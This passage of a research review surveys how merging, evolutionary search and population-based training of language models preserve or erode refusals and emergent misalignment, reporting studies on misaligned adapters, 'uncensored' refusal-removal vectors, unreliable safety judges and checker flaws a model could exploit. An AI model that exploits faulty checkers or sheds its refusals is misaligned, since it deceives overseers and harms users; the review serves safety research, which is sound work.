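Merging two misaligned parents preserved between 83% and 96% of their broad misalignment across the whole range of proportions. Merging a misaligned parent with a benign one in equal parts removed essentially all of it. As with averaged reward models, adding more parents to a merge does not dilute a fault that they all share.

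Merging with a benign adapter removed less of the narrow behaviour, giving harmful medical answers, than of the broad misalignment. In a mix of 60% Qwen trained on bad medical advice and 40% benign adapter, 37% of the harmful medical answers remained, compared with 10% of the broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two behaviours in 28 combinations of checkpoint and proportion. The narrow behaviour persisted significantly better in 22 of them, and the broad misalignment in none. The pattern was the same on Llama with two other benign merge partners, one trained for mathematics and one for retrieval.

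Broad misalignment is easier to notice than dangerous medical advice, but it disappears first when models are merged. A developer who merges a model they have doubts about with benign ones might therefore ask the merged model some general questions, find nothing wrong and release it while it still gives dangerous medical advice.

The weights also seem to store the narrow behaviour more redundantly than the broad one. When the researchers kept a random 60% of an adapter's changes without merging in anything else, about 30% of the narrow behaviour survived in Qwen, and never more than about 10% of the broad one. Neither behaviour depends on many tiny changes. Keeping only the largest quarter of the changes preserved 74% of Qwen's broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow behaviour, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither.

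In one control, the retrieval adapter left part of both behaviours in place when the researchers scaled it to match the size of the misaligned one. At its natural size, a 10% share of it removed both completely. Since only the scaling changed, this is good evidence from a language model that the size of a change affects the result of a merge. It also shows that merging with a well-aligned model can sometimes remove a fault entirely.

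Merging can't produce some behaviours. Zhou and Rodolà also studied models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. One model trained on two tasks together recovered 23.7% of the secret words that other models had learned to hide. Models trained on either task alone recovered at most 9.5%, and no merge of them exceeded 12.6%. If a safety behaviour likewise appears only when a model trains on several tasks together, no search over merges of separate specialists will find it.

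These experiments used only adapters, with just eight general questions and eight more for each narrow field. The judging was fairly reliable. A second judge model agreed with the first at 0.79, where 1 is perfect, and one human rater who checked 62 answers agreed at 0.80.

### The same benign skill on different chat models

In the three studies above, the behaviour of interest was in a task vector, and the other vectors in the merge could weaken its effect. Many hobbyists instead start from a chat model that is already safe and add a skill to it, so the safety training is in the starting weights and the merge includes it at full strength. Ma and colleagues studied this case with three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They added to each model either a mathematics task vector or one from an "uncensored" version of the same model. Using four merging methods and five coefficients, they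 made 120 merges and tested each on 400 HarmBench prompts. They counted an answer as harmful only if two judges both labelled it harmful.

| Chat model | Attack success rate alone (%) | With mathematics (%) | With the uncensored vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 10.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 7.7 | 30.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3 | 65.0 | 59.0 |

These figures are for task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.6. The mathematics vector made Mistral much less safe, even slightly less safe than the uncensored vector did. It appeared to make the other two models safer. Ma and colleagues conclude that the effect of a benign merge depends on how robust the chat model's initial safety training was. This conclusion rests on one case, because Mistral is the only model in the full experiment with weak safety training. However, Hammoud and colleagues' Mistral merges also fell further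 below their safest parent than their Llama merges did.

At a coefficient of 1, where the merge is the fine-tuned model, Mistral's rate was 65.2%, so the damage came from the mathematics training itself. Lowering the coefficient to 0.4 reduced the rate only to 62.0%.

The effect on safety also depends on the type of benign training. Adding a coding skill to Qwen raised its attack success rate from 20% to 24%, and adding a fine-tune on general instructions raised it to 28%.

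The apparent safety gain on Qwen and Llama was mostly an artefact of judging. Many of the answers behind it were to requests for copyrighted text, and the two judges labelled a fair number of the original chat models' answers harmful but fewer of the merges'. Ma and colleagues ran HarmBench's own check for these requests, which looks for actual reproduction of the text, on a subset of the answers. It flagged none from either the original models or the mathematics merges, so there was no harm for the merge to reduce. A search with a safety term based on those judges would have rewarded the mathematics vector for an improvement that largely didn't exist.

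### What a fixed list of harmful prompts misses

A fixed list of requests measures how a model responds to people who ask once and accept the answer. Ma and colleagues also tested how models respond to determined attempts to get around their refusals. They extended the comparison to six chat models, each merged with a mathematics skill, and used 50 of the harmful requests.

A low compliance rate on the fixed prompts did not predict a low rate under pressure. The merge based on Gemma-2-9B complied with 2% of the fixed prompts, the lowest rate of the six, but with 60% under pressure. The merges based on Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-14B both complied with 14% of the fixed prompts. Under pressure, the Phi merge again complied with 14%, while the Qwen merge complied with 70%. With 50 requests, the standard error can reach 7 points, which is small compared with the increases for the Gemma and Qwen merges.

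The Gemma merge inherited this weakness from its parent. The unmerged model had complied with 64% under the same pressure, a flaw that the fixed prompts had never revealed. A search that used those prompts for its safety term would have ranked the Gemma merge first of the six, and could not have detected whether a refusal would hold on a second attempt.

Judges are also less reliable on this kind of test. Ma and colleagues' two-judge rule reached an agreement of only 0.66 with their hand labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judge models with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' accuracy often falls close to chance on answers from models under attack. Its sample leaned towards hard cases, because it contained only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The judges should do better on ordinary refusals.

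### Why the studies disagree about methods

Kozodoi and colleagues found that TIES preserved far more of the safety expert's refusals than averaging did. Zhou and Rodolà found that TIES preserved less misalignment than a plain mix. When a benign adapter made up 10% of the merge, the plain mix kept 85% of Qwen's broad misalignment and TIES kept 48%. TIES removed the most misalignment, or nearly the most, at every proportion they tried. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the choice among four methods changed the attack success rate by no more than about 3.5 points.

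The set-ups differ in ways that could account for much of this.

| Study | Where the behaviour was | Task vectors in the merge | Effect of TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozodoi and colleagues | In one expert | Five | Kept the most refusals at the largest size |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Refusals in one parent, ratings in the other | Two | Kept refusals, lost ratings |
| Zhou and Rodolà | In one or both parents | Two | Removed more misalignment than a plain mix |
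| Ma and colleagues | In the chat model | One | Hardly any |

Ma and colleagues added one task vector at a time, so TIES had no sign conflicts to resolve. With five experts, TIES was compared with an average that cut the safety expert's changes to a fifth, so almost any method that avoided this dilution would look good. In Zhou and Rodolà's 10% mix, a plain merge kept nine tenths of the misaligned adapter's changes, so TIES could only reduce them. On this reading, TIES preserves a behaviour that a plain merge would heavily dilute, but damages one that a plain merge would leave mostly intact. Testing this would require comparing the methods at equal strength, which none of the four studies did.

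The two studies also tested different behaviours. TIES kept a good behaviour in Kozodoi and colleagues' study and removed a bad one in Zhou and Rodolà's. A developer would want both results, but there is no reason to think that TIES distinguishes good behaviours from bad ones.

### Is the base model a safety floor?

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, which merged chat models with their own base models in 2025, takes a more reassuring view. A base model here is the model before any safety training, whereas Ma and colleagues started with models already trained for chat. The paper calls the base model the "Safety Floor" and argues that any merge of a chat model with its base is inherently at least as safe as the base alone.

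The part of the argument about misuse is reasonable. The base model is already public, so anyone who wants a model without safety training can download it, and the merge gives them nothing new. But the base model's availability doesn't help people who use a merged chatbot and expect it to behave like a chatbot.

The other part is about behaviour, and the paper's own results don't quite bear it out.

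| Model | ToxiGen safety score (higher is safer) | Hazardous knowledge on WMDP (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, base | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| Half base, half chat | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 10% base, 90% chat | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, chat | 86.4 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| Half base, half chat | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 10% base, 90% chat | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 82.8 | 58.4 |

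All nine Qwen blends scored below the base model on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma blends scored worse than the base on WMDP. The gaps are at most 2.6 points and may partly be noise, so the base model's score was still roughly the lower limit for safety on these benchmarks. Replacing just a tenth of Qwen's chat weights with base weights erased the chat model's whole advantage over the base on ToxiGen, far more than a proportional 10% loss.

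*Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) is more cautious about a related method, which takes the merged model's upper layers from the base model. It warns that the merged model may not fully retain the chat model's safety behaviour, and advises testing for it.

The weights of a blend of a chat model and its base lie on the straight line between theirs, so one can at least hope that its behaviour also lies between theirs, making it at least as safe as the less safe of the two. The case for expecting such a minimum is much weaker when a merge combines several experts, because its weights can overshoot those of all its parents when the merging coefficients add up to more than 1.

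Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal signal is above 0.5, and that the signal is 1.0 in the chat model but has fallen to 0.7 in each of two specialists. All three models refuse. Task arithmetic with both coefficients at 1 adds the two drops of 0.3, which lowers the signal to 0.4, so the merged model complies even though every parent would have refused. Averaging the specialists would have kept the signal at 0.7, and the merged model would still refuse.

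The 2025 paper shows that multiplying a task vector by much more than 1 can badly damage a model. As the coefficient on a chat model's task vector rose from 1.1 to 2.0, the model's score for following instructions fell from 75.4% to 10.3%.

Even a true average of several expert models isn't guaranteed to be as safe as its least safe parent, because the effects of safety-trained weights on refusals don't simply add up. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes experiments that copied blocks of weights from safety-trained models into versions without safety training. With some combinations of blocks, adding another safety-trained block made the model refuse fewer malicious prompts. This makes it less surprising that the three-model merge of 2024 was less safe than any of its parents.

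## Other ways to keep safety during the search

A merged model can be less safe than any of its parents, so a developer who wants to preserve refusals during a search has to protect them deliberately. Hammoud and colleagues did this by adding a weighted safety term to the fitness score. A developer can also combine the benchmark and safety scores by a different rule, or use a merging method that protects refusals in every candidate it builds.

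### Three ways to combine accuracy and safety

Suppose a search has produced three models, with these invented scores.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Safe-response rate (%) | Accuracy + safety | 3 × accuracy + safety | 4 × accuracy + safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 150 | 310 | 390 |
| B | 74 | 90 | 164 | 312 | 386 |
| C | 68 | 97 | 165 | 301 | 369 |

With a weighted sum, C wins if accuracy counts once, B if it counts three times and A if it counts four times. Whoever sets the weight has to decide in advance how many points of safety a point of accuracy is worth. Even raising the weight from 3 to 4 replaces a model that answers 10% of harmful prompts unsafely with one that does so for 30%. The right weight also depends on the units. Hammoud and colleagues applied their α of 0.3 to losses on reference answers, so it would mean something quite different for percentages.

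With a minimum standard, the developer discards every model below a set level on one score and ranks the rest on the other. If the minimum safe-response rate is 85%, A is discarded and B beats C on accuracy. Waymo's engineers had set such a minimum for detecting pedestrians. The developer has to choose an acceptable level, which is often easier than choosing an exchange rate between the two scores. But safety above the minimum doesn't affect the ranking, so B would still win if its safe-response rate were only 86%.

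Noise also affects floors. On 200 harmful prompts, a model with a true safe-response rate of 83% will score 85% or more about a quarter of the time. A search that tries hundreds of candidates will let many such models through, so it makes sense to set the floor a little high and test the winner on new prompts.

The third option is to keep the whole Pareto front. A, B and C are all on it, because none of them beats another on both scores. A fourth model with 72% accuracy and 88% safety would not be on it, because B beats it on both. In their survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) count it as an advantage that nobody has to fix a single weighting in advance. Someone still has to pick a model at the end, but by then they can see how much accuracy they would give up for each extra point of safety.

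A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise. If B's safe-response rate were 83% instead of 90%, B would still be on the Pareto front, but no weight would select it. B would beat C only if accuracy counted more than 2.33 times as much as safety, and would beat A only if accuracy counted less than 2.17 times as much. A safety floor of 80% would select B.

### Evolving adapters for several scores

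Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *EvoPref*, tried Pareto selection on a language model. They evolved 32 adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct over 50 generations. In each generation, all the adapters answered the same 256 prompts and received three scores. A reward model scored helpfulness, Llama Guard 3 scored harmlessness, and 100 questions from TruthfulQA scored honesty. The selection method, NSGA-II, then works like this:

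1. Find the adapters on the Pareto front and give them rank 1.
2. Set those aside, find the front among the others and give it rank 2, and so on.
3. Draw two adapters at random and make the one with the better rank a parent. If they tie, choose the one with fewer similar scores around it, which keeps the population varied.
4. Add random noise to the parent's weights. Three times in ten, also blend it with an adapter from an archive of earlier successes.

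Guo and colleagues tested the results on 500 adversarial prompts and report medians over 30 runs.

| Method | Safe answers (%) | RewardBench, a test of human preferences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with a weighted sum of the three scores | 88.8 | 74.0 |
| KTO, the safest of four gradient methods | 90.0 | 74.1 |
| MOEA/D, another multi-objective search | 90.1 | 74.5 |
| EvoPref | 91.2 | 75.5 |
| EvoPref, adapter picked for safety | 93.8 | 74.8 |

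The most useful result is probably the range of choices, whereas a weighted sum would have returned just one model. Adapters at one end of the front scored above 0.85 on helpfulness and 0.76 on harmlessness, while those at the other end scored 0.72 on helpfulness and above 0.95 on harmlessness.

The 2.4-point lead over the weighted sum is weaker evidence about the scoring rule, because the two searches also used different algorithms. CMA-ES usually adjusts far fewer numbers than the several million in each of these adapters. Llama Guard 3 also judged safety both during the search and in the final test, so the search may have favored adapters that benefit from its mistakes. More importantly for merging, none of the three scores measured a skill such as mathematics. The experiment shows that Pareto selection can find safer adapters, but it doesn't test whether models keep refusing harmful requests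 when the search selects for skill.

### A comparison of rules on software

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) compared the scoring rules more directly, but it evolved the software around a model, such as its prompts, tools and checks, and left the model's weights fixed. The model wrote code. One score was the share of tasks on which the code worked, and the other was the share on which it withstood a known attack.

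Their own rule looks at how far a candidate falls short of the best value found so far on each score, and ranks candidates by the larger shortfall:

penalty = max(w₁ × shortfall in function, w₂ × shortfall in security)

In the invented example with equal weights, the penalties for A, B and C are proportional to 27, 7 and 12, so B is selected because its penalty is lowest. An equally weighted sum picks C instead. The search runs several pairs of weights side by side and keeps a good candidate for each.

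| Rule for accepting candidates | Code works (%) | Code is secure (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Function only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Minimum standard | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Largest shortfall | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

Yu and colleagues argue that a search using a weighted sum gives up security whenever function is easier to gain, so it settles too early. A minimum standard does not reward further improvements in security once a candidate passes. The second explanation fits the results well. The first fits them less well, because the weighted sum also did worse on function, which is what giving up security should have improved.

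The two scores barely conflicted in this task. In a separate run with only the largest-shortfall rule, one candidate in the last generation was the best on both. The table may therefore be better evidence of which rule keeps a search progressing than of how to settle a real trade-off. That run left out the system's two other main components and reached only 76.7% on security. Each figure comes from about 30 tasks, the same ones the search used.

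On unfamiliar tasks, the full system kept 20.0 of the 36.6 points it had gained in security. A rival system that combined both scores into one reward had gained 20.0 points during its search and kept none of them, though it also differed in other ways.

A floor can protect usefulness instead of safety. In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise evolved software around a fixed model. They allowed a candidate to have offspring only if it could still do its job, then used a Pareto front to choose parents among the candidates that qualified. This stops a search from making an agent "safe" by making it useless. For a merged chatbot, a floor on the share of harmless requests it answers would do the same.

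### Merging back toward the safe original

These rules all depend on a safety score, which is only as reliable as its prompts and its judge. Several merging methods try to protect refusals without scoring each candidate for safety.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) describe the simplest method in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They fine-tune a safe chat model on a new task, then take a weighted average of the fine-tuned and original models, with the fine-tuned model's share set to λ. This is the same as shrinking the task vector by multiplying it by λ. The method needs no safety examples, only the original chat model, which the developer already has. They tested it on three model families and four tasks (reasoning, medical advice, coding and using software tools). It often brought attack success rates close to the original model's while maintaining or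 improving performance on the task.

They chose λ by performance on a validation set for the task, which makes this a small search that selects by skill. The search preserves safety when a blend does as well as the fully fine-tuned model. If skill kept rising up to λ = 1, the same rule would pick the fine-tuned model and restore no safety. Shrinking the task vector also doesn't always help. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, it barely reduced the damage that a mathematics vector did to Mistral.

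### Repairing only the damaged layers

Blending every layer weakens the new skill everywhere, including in layers where it did no harm. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, repair only the layers that seem to have lost safety:

1. Fine-tune the chat model on the task, using an adapter.
2. Train a second adapter on 100 to 2,500 examples of safe answers to harmful prompts, and keep the version that gives the fewest harmful answers.
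3. For each layer, subtract the weights of the model before alignment from those of the chat model. The difference, V, shows how alignment changed that layer.
4. Project the task adapter's change onto the directions in V, and measure the cosine between the change and its projection. A low cosine means that the change points away from what alignment did.
5. If the cosine is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, blend that layer with the same layer of the safe adapter. Leave the other layers alone.

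They compared this with merging back on models fine-tuned for GSM8K. The harmful prompts came from a test called DirectHarm.

| Model | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answers (%) | Qwen-2.5-7B: GSM8K (%) | Qwen-2.5-7B: harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 73.8 | 11.3 | 54.6 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 78.2 | 28.3 | 77.0 | 22.1 |
| Merged back | 77.1 | 13.5 | 65.7 | 17.7 |
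| SafeMERGE | 78.5 | 8.8 | 78.4 | 10.1 |

Merging back worked well on Llama, but on Qwen it lost half of the improvement in mathematics. SafeMERGE kept all of the improvement on both models, and the models it produced gave fewer harmful answers than the original chat models. However, it had the advantage of a second adapter that added new safety training. The main results also don't include a test of over-refusal, so some of the reduction in harmful answers may come from excess caution.

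The direction of a change was a much better guide than its size. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by distance instead of cosine, Llama's GSM8K score fell to 42.1%, and the model still gave harmful answers to 17.4% of the prompts. A layer can change a lot while learning mathematics without losing any refusals. The cosine is imperfect too, because V includes everything the chat model learned after its base version, such as how to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

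### Separating conflicting changes

SafeMERGE repairs one fine-tuned model. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, deal with merges of several specialists, where one model's changes can overwrite another's. (They are a different team from the Ma and colleagues who tested merges under attack.) TIES settles such conflicts by size, which can discard a small change that refusals depend on. LED-Merging instead estimates how much each weight matters:

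1. *Locate.* Run example questions for each task through the base model and the specialist. For every weight, calculate the average size of the weight times the slope of the loss. A high value means that the answers depend heavily on that weight.
2. *Elect.* For each specialist, keep only the weights that score highly in both the base model and the specialist.
3. *Disjoin.* Drop any weight that more than one specialist has kept, so that it stays at its base value.
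4. *Merge.* Add the surviving changes to the base model.

If refusals and mathematics both depend on the same weight, LED-Merging therefore applies neither model's change to it.

The largest test combined a Llama 3 chat model with specialists in mathematics and code.

| Model | Attack success rate on HarmBench (%) | GSM8K (%) | MBPP, a coding test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 21.5 | 81.1 | 1.0 |
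| Mathematics specialist | 42.0 | 79.0 | not tested |
| Coding specialist | 61.3 | not tested | 33.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 32.0 | 13.1 | 21.8 |
| TIES | 41.3 | 53.0 | 50.2 |
| Model Stock | 23.3 | 52.9 | 47.8 |
| LED-Merging | 20.8 | 52.4 | 44.6 |

LED-Merging had half the attack success rate of TIES and was about as safe as the chat model. But it scored only 52.4% on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, almost 29 points below the chat model, so adding the mathematics specialist did not improve mathematics. According to the abstract, the method preserves 95% of performance, with this GSM8K score as the example, but the score is only about two thirds of the specialist's. The merged model outperformed its parents only in coding.

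Model Stock, an older method that uses the angles between task vectors to set the proportions, did almost as well as LED-Merging on HarmBench and slightly better on both skills. The safety gap was larger on SORRY-Bench, where the LED-Merging model complied with 10.4% of harmful requests and the Model Stock model with 17.8%.

Both the safety gain and the loss of skill were larger on Mistral. A merge of its chat model with a mathematics specialist had an attack success rate of 16.0%, compared with 62.0% for TIES. But the merge gained almost none of the specialist's mathematical skill, scoring 50.3% on GSM8K, compared with 50.2% for the chat model and 75.4% for the specialist.

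### Removing the part that weakens refusals

Ma and colleagues proposed a more targeted method, SubSafe-Merge. It requires a copy of the chat model from which somebody has already removed the refusals. Such copies are public for many open models. The method has three steps:

1. Subtract the copy's weights from the chat model's. In each layer, find the few directions that account for most of the difference. These are the directions that refusing seems to depend on.
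2. Split each new task vector into the part that lies along those directions and the part at right angles to them, and delete the first part.
3. Merge what is left in the usual way.

If a task vector had two numbers and refusals depended only on the first, (−0.6, 0.8) would become (0, 0.8). The merge would keep the second change in full and not affect refusals.

The team tested this by adding the "uncensored" vector to their chat models. On Qwen, the attack success rate was 46.0% with an ordinary merge and 18.2% with SubSafe-Merge, slightly below the original model's 19.5%. Qwen's GSM8K score was 80% with both methods. On Llama, SubSafe-Merge lowered the attack success rate from 30.7% to 18.0% and raised the GSM8K score from 69% to 71%. On Mistral, it brought the rate back to the original model's 48%, which is still high, because the method can't make a model safer than it was before the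 merge.

This was close to an ideal case, because the uncensored models had lost their refusals by the same technique as the copies that defined the directions. About 99% of the uncensored vector's squared length lay along those directions. When the team used a model that someone had uncensored by ordinary fine-tuning, the overlap was only about 0.1%, and the attack success rate fell only from 47% to 45%. The method also did not help with a general instruction fine-tune that had made Qwen somewhat less safe.

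The mathematics vectors also had an overlap of about 0.1%, so SubSafe-Merge leaves them almost untouched, which helps preserve mathematical skill. But the mathematics vector had made Mistral much less safe, and nearly all of that damage must come from changes that SubSafe-Merge would keep. SubSafe-Merge is useful against one known way of removing refusals, but it doesn't protect against benign training that happens to weaken them.

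### Anchoring refusals during training

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* also protects specific parts of a model, but does so during training. Its "evolution" is gradient training on problems the model generates, or on its own answers, without selecting among candidates. It is relevant because it compares protecting the model's internals with rewarding safe answers.

After 500 steps of training on reasoning, the refusal rate on harmful prompts had fallen from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen3-4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma-2-2B and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

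To prevent it, *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* uses transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that break down a layer's activity into many separate features, few of them active at once. The researchers calculated how much each feature contributed to refusals on three collections of harmful prompts, and kept those that mattered in all three. These made up less than 2% of the features. Switching them off in Llama cut refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing an equal number of random features had no consistent effect. The researchers then trained the models on

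objective = task reward − λ × drift of the refusal features from their original activity

The model can change freely as long as these features keep responding to prompts as they did before.

| Model and length of training | Refusals, no protection (%) | Refusals, anchored (%) | Reasoning score, no protection → anchored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.9 | 98.5 | 64.7 → 64.6 |
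| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.2 | 95.8 | 45.8 → 45.4 |

Anchoring did better than the safety reward. Anchoring kept refusals above 95%, and reasoning improved about as much as without protection, while the safety reward, a penalty for unsafe answers, had reduced those gains. The researchers report this comparison only as plotted curves and a description. A different weight on the safety reward might have narrowed the gap, since the weight made a large difference in Hammoud and colleagues' search.

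Stronger anchoring (a larger λ) made the models refuse more harmless requests, which the table doesn't show. The researchers say only that these refusals stayed below 18% at their recommended setting. A chatbot that refused ordinary questions at close to that rate would be hard to sell. The paper is also inconsistent about λ, which is 0.1 in one passage and 0.8 in another. The unprotected Gemma-2-9B has the same refusal score as Qwen3-4B to two decimal places, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

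### Single merges and repeated searches

The four merging papers tested their protections on single merges, not inside an evolutionary search.

| Method | Models it needs | Safety data it needs | How the developers set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging back | The aligned original | None | By validation score on the task |
| SafeMERGE | The aligned original and its unaligned base | 100 to 2,500 examples | By comparing thresholds and proportions |
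| LED-Merging | The base model and an aligned model | Example questions and answers | By grid search |
| SubSafe-Merge | The aligned original and a copy without refusals | None | Fixed merge coefficient in the main test |

Each method relies on an aligned model that the developer trusts. If that model has a hidden weakness, the protection will preserve it.

The weighted safety term has the most direct evidence from evolutionary merging, which comes from Hammoud and colleagues' test and Zhao and colleagues' later medical merges. The medical study also came closest to combining a built-in protection with a search, because it removed the overlap between its safety vector and the medical task vector before using CMA-ES to choose the proportions. Pareto selection has been tested to some extent with a kind of merging, since EvoPref's search blended adapters as well as mutating them, but that search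 had no skill to preserve.

A search could weaken some of these protections if it controlled their settings. Djuhera and colleagues found that a higher threshold in SafeMERGE repairs more layers and makes the model safer, but eventually reduces its skill. A search that scored only skill would therefore tend to lower the threshold until few layers were repaired. In merging back, it would raise λ towards 1 whenever that improved accuracy. The developer would have to choose these settings before the search starts and keep them constant.

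SubSafe-Merge should hold up better under a search over merge coefficients. If P picks out the part of a change that lies along the refusal directions, then

P(λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = λ₁Pτ₁ + λ₂Pτ₂

After the deletion step, Pτ₁ and Pτ₂ are both zero, so their weighted sum is zero whatever coefficients the search tries. Merging the results again in later generations wouldn't bring the deleted part back. But the search could still favour recipes that weaken refusals through changes in other directions, and only a safety test of the candidates would reveal this.

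## Population-based training of language models

Evolutionary merging spread quickly because it combines finished models without further training. Population-based training, which has to train every candidate, reached language models much later. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple wrote that it had still seen little use in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a large body of text. They don't say why, but the likely reasons are cost, noisy scores and uneven run times, and their system addresses each of these.

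Population-based training is resource-intensive partly because it holds many models at once. Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) note in *PopuLoRA* that several full 7-billion-parameter models strain one machine's memory, and that copying one over another also takes substantial resources. Both teams therefore train adapters, so each copy moves megabytes instead of gigabytes. Training still takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues used four NVIDIA B200 processors for each of eight learners over 66 hours, a total of 2,112 processor-hours.

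Validation competes with training for the same processors, so validation sets stay small and scores are noisy. The original algorithm's simplest rule overwrites the bottom fifth of workers however narrow the gap in scores, so some workers would be overwritten because of bad luck. Run times also differ, because a setting such as the number of answers sampled per problem can greatly change the length of a training step. Comparing each worker's latest checkpoint would therefore favour workers that had used more computing time over those that had used it well.

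### Keep, perturb or replace

Population-Based Post-Training uses reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. In most of the tasks, a program marks each answer and the model trains to get more of them right. Every learner runs this loop:

1. *Train* for a while under the current settings.
2. *Evaluate* a recent checkpoint on the validation set, and save its weights, settings and score in shared storage.
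3. *Compare* the score with each peer's most recent checkpoint that had used no more running time. Leave out peers whose jobs have stalled.
4. *Decide* whether to keep the current state, perturb the settings or replace the weights.

Only a learner in the lowest-scoring quarter, which means two of eight, has to change anything. What it does depends on its gap to the best peer:

perturb if the gap exceeds the larger of 0.1 × spread and 2% of the best score

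replace if the gap exceeds the larger of spread and 5% of the best score

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose the best peer scores 60% and the spread is 2 points. The thresholds are then 1.2 and 3 points, so a low-ranked learner at 59% continues unchanged, one at 58% gets new settings, and one at 56% has its weights replaced. A learner that is only slightly behind therefore gets time to catch up, which gives some protection to learners that improve late.

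A learner that needs replacing draws a donor at random from a pool of the best 30% of current peers, plus up to ten past checkpoints that scored at least as high as the best current one. The learner copies the donor's weights, takes each setting from either the donor or itself with equal chance, and then mutates the settings. In the main experiments, each setting had a 20% chance of changing. Numeric settings went up or down by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5, and the search could also switch between two reinforcement-learning algorithms.

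Past checkpoints let the population recover if every learner has deteriorated. However, a checkpoint that once scored far above its true ability by luck also stays in storage for the whole run, and it remains eligible as a donor until a current learner beats that score.

### Eight linked learners against eight separate ones

Xu and colleagues compared a population of eight with eight independent runs that had the same starting model, hand-tuned initial settings and training time. They used Qwen3.5-4B on the benchmarks Enigmata (logic puzzles), Nemotron (mathematics, science, code and instructions) and AppWorld (everyday tasks that an agent completes by writing code). They used the 9-billion-parameter version on Gaia2 (personal-assistant tasks) and in a second test on Nemotron.

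The table shows test scores from the last fifth of training. "Chosen" means the learner with the highest validation score, the one a developer would normally release.

| Benchmark | Validation tasks | Mean of 8, separate → linked (%) | Chosen learner, separate → linked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 229 | 75.4 → 77.6 | 78.0 → 78.1 |
| Nemotron, 4B | 512 | 49.3 → 60.6 | 56.8 → 62.0 |
| Nemotron, 9B | 512 | 55.0 → 63.8 | 59.4 → 64.1 |
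| AppWorld, normal | 55 | 77.0 → 84.7 | 78.5 → 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 55 | 56.8 → 63.2 | 68.4 → 64.2 |

On Gaia2, which had 153 validation tasks, the linked population also had the higher mean.

The means slightly overstate the method's benefit, because copying good learners over bad ones raises the average even if the best learner gains nothing. On Enigmata, the mean rose while the best learner gained almost nothing. The gains for the chosen learner on Nemotron are more convincing, and a rerun with another random seed gave a mean of 59.8%, close to the original.

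The AppWorld challenge result is the opposite, and the tiny validation set may be part of the reason. With 55 tasks and a 50% success rate, a score has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. Testing every learner twice on the same tasks reduces the noise in comparisons between them but doesn't remove it. If the best peer scored 80%, the replacement threshold could be as low as 4 points, or about two tasks. By the end, the linked learner with the lowest validation score did better on the challenge test (67.2%) than the one with the highest (64.2%), so validation scores no longer distinguished good learners from slightly worse ones.

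The largest benefit came when the initial settings were poor. The team reran Enigmata with, among other changes, twice the learning rate and smaller batches. The separate runs improved, then collapsed to a mean of 40.9%. The linked population reached 76.4%, almost as high as with good settings, and its median learning rate ended at about a quarter of the starting value. Copying without mutation reached 70.1%, so most of the gain over the separate runs came from restarting collapsed learners from ones that had not collapsed.

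With good initial settings on Enigmata, mutation did not improve the score (77.6% with it, 77.7% without). On Nemotron, varied settings and continued mutation were not enough without copying. Eight learners that started with the population's varied settings but never interacted averaged 45.9%, and learners that mutated their settings but never copied each other averaged 52.2%. Models trained from scratch with a blend of the population's final settings beat the ordinary runs but not the population.

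The search also varied how the models answered at test time. When the team fixed the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, the Nemotron mean fell from 60.6% to 58.6%. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from better test-time settings rather than better weights.

### What the validation score could detect

Fitness in these experiments was the share of validation tasks that a learner completed correctly. This score was initially flawed even as a measure of skill. About half the boards in Enigmata's sliding-tile puzzles were unsolvable by mistake, so a model that always answered "no solution" would have been right about half the time. The checker for an arithmetic game accepted forbidden operators. Xu and colleagues fixed these faults before the main runs. If they had not, a separate validation set would have been little help, since a trick that exploits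 a faulty checker in training also works in validation.

They didn't test refusals, honesty or any other safety behaviour before or after training, so the method's effect on safety is unmeasured. Training may have weakened these behaviours, because it had no penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, and *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* found that training on reasoning alone can erode refusals. But that effect would occur in the separate runs too. All eight linked learners start from the same model, so selection can't act on differences in refusals until training creates them.

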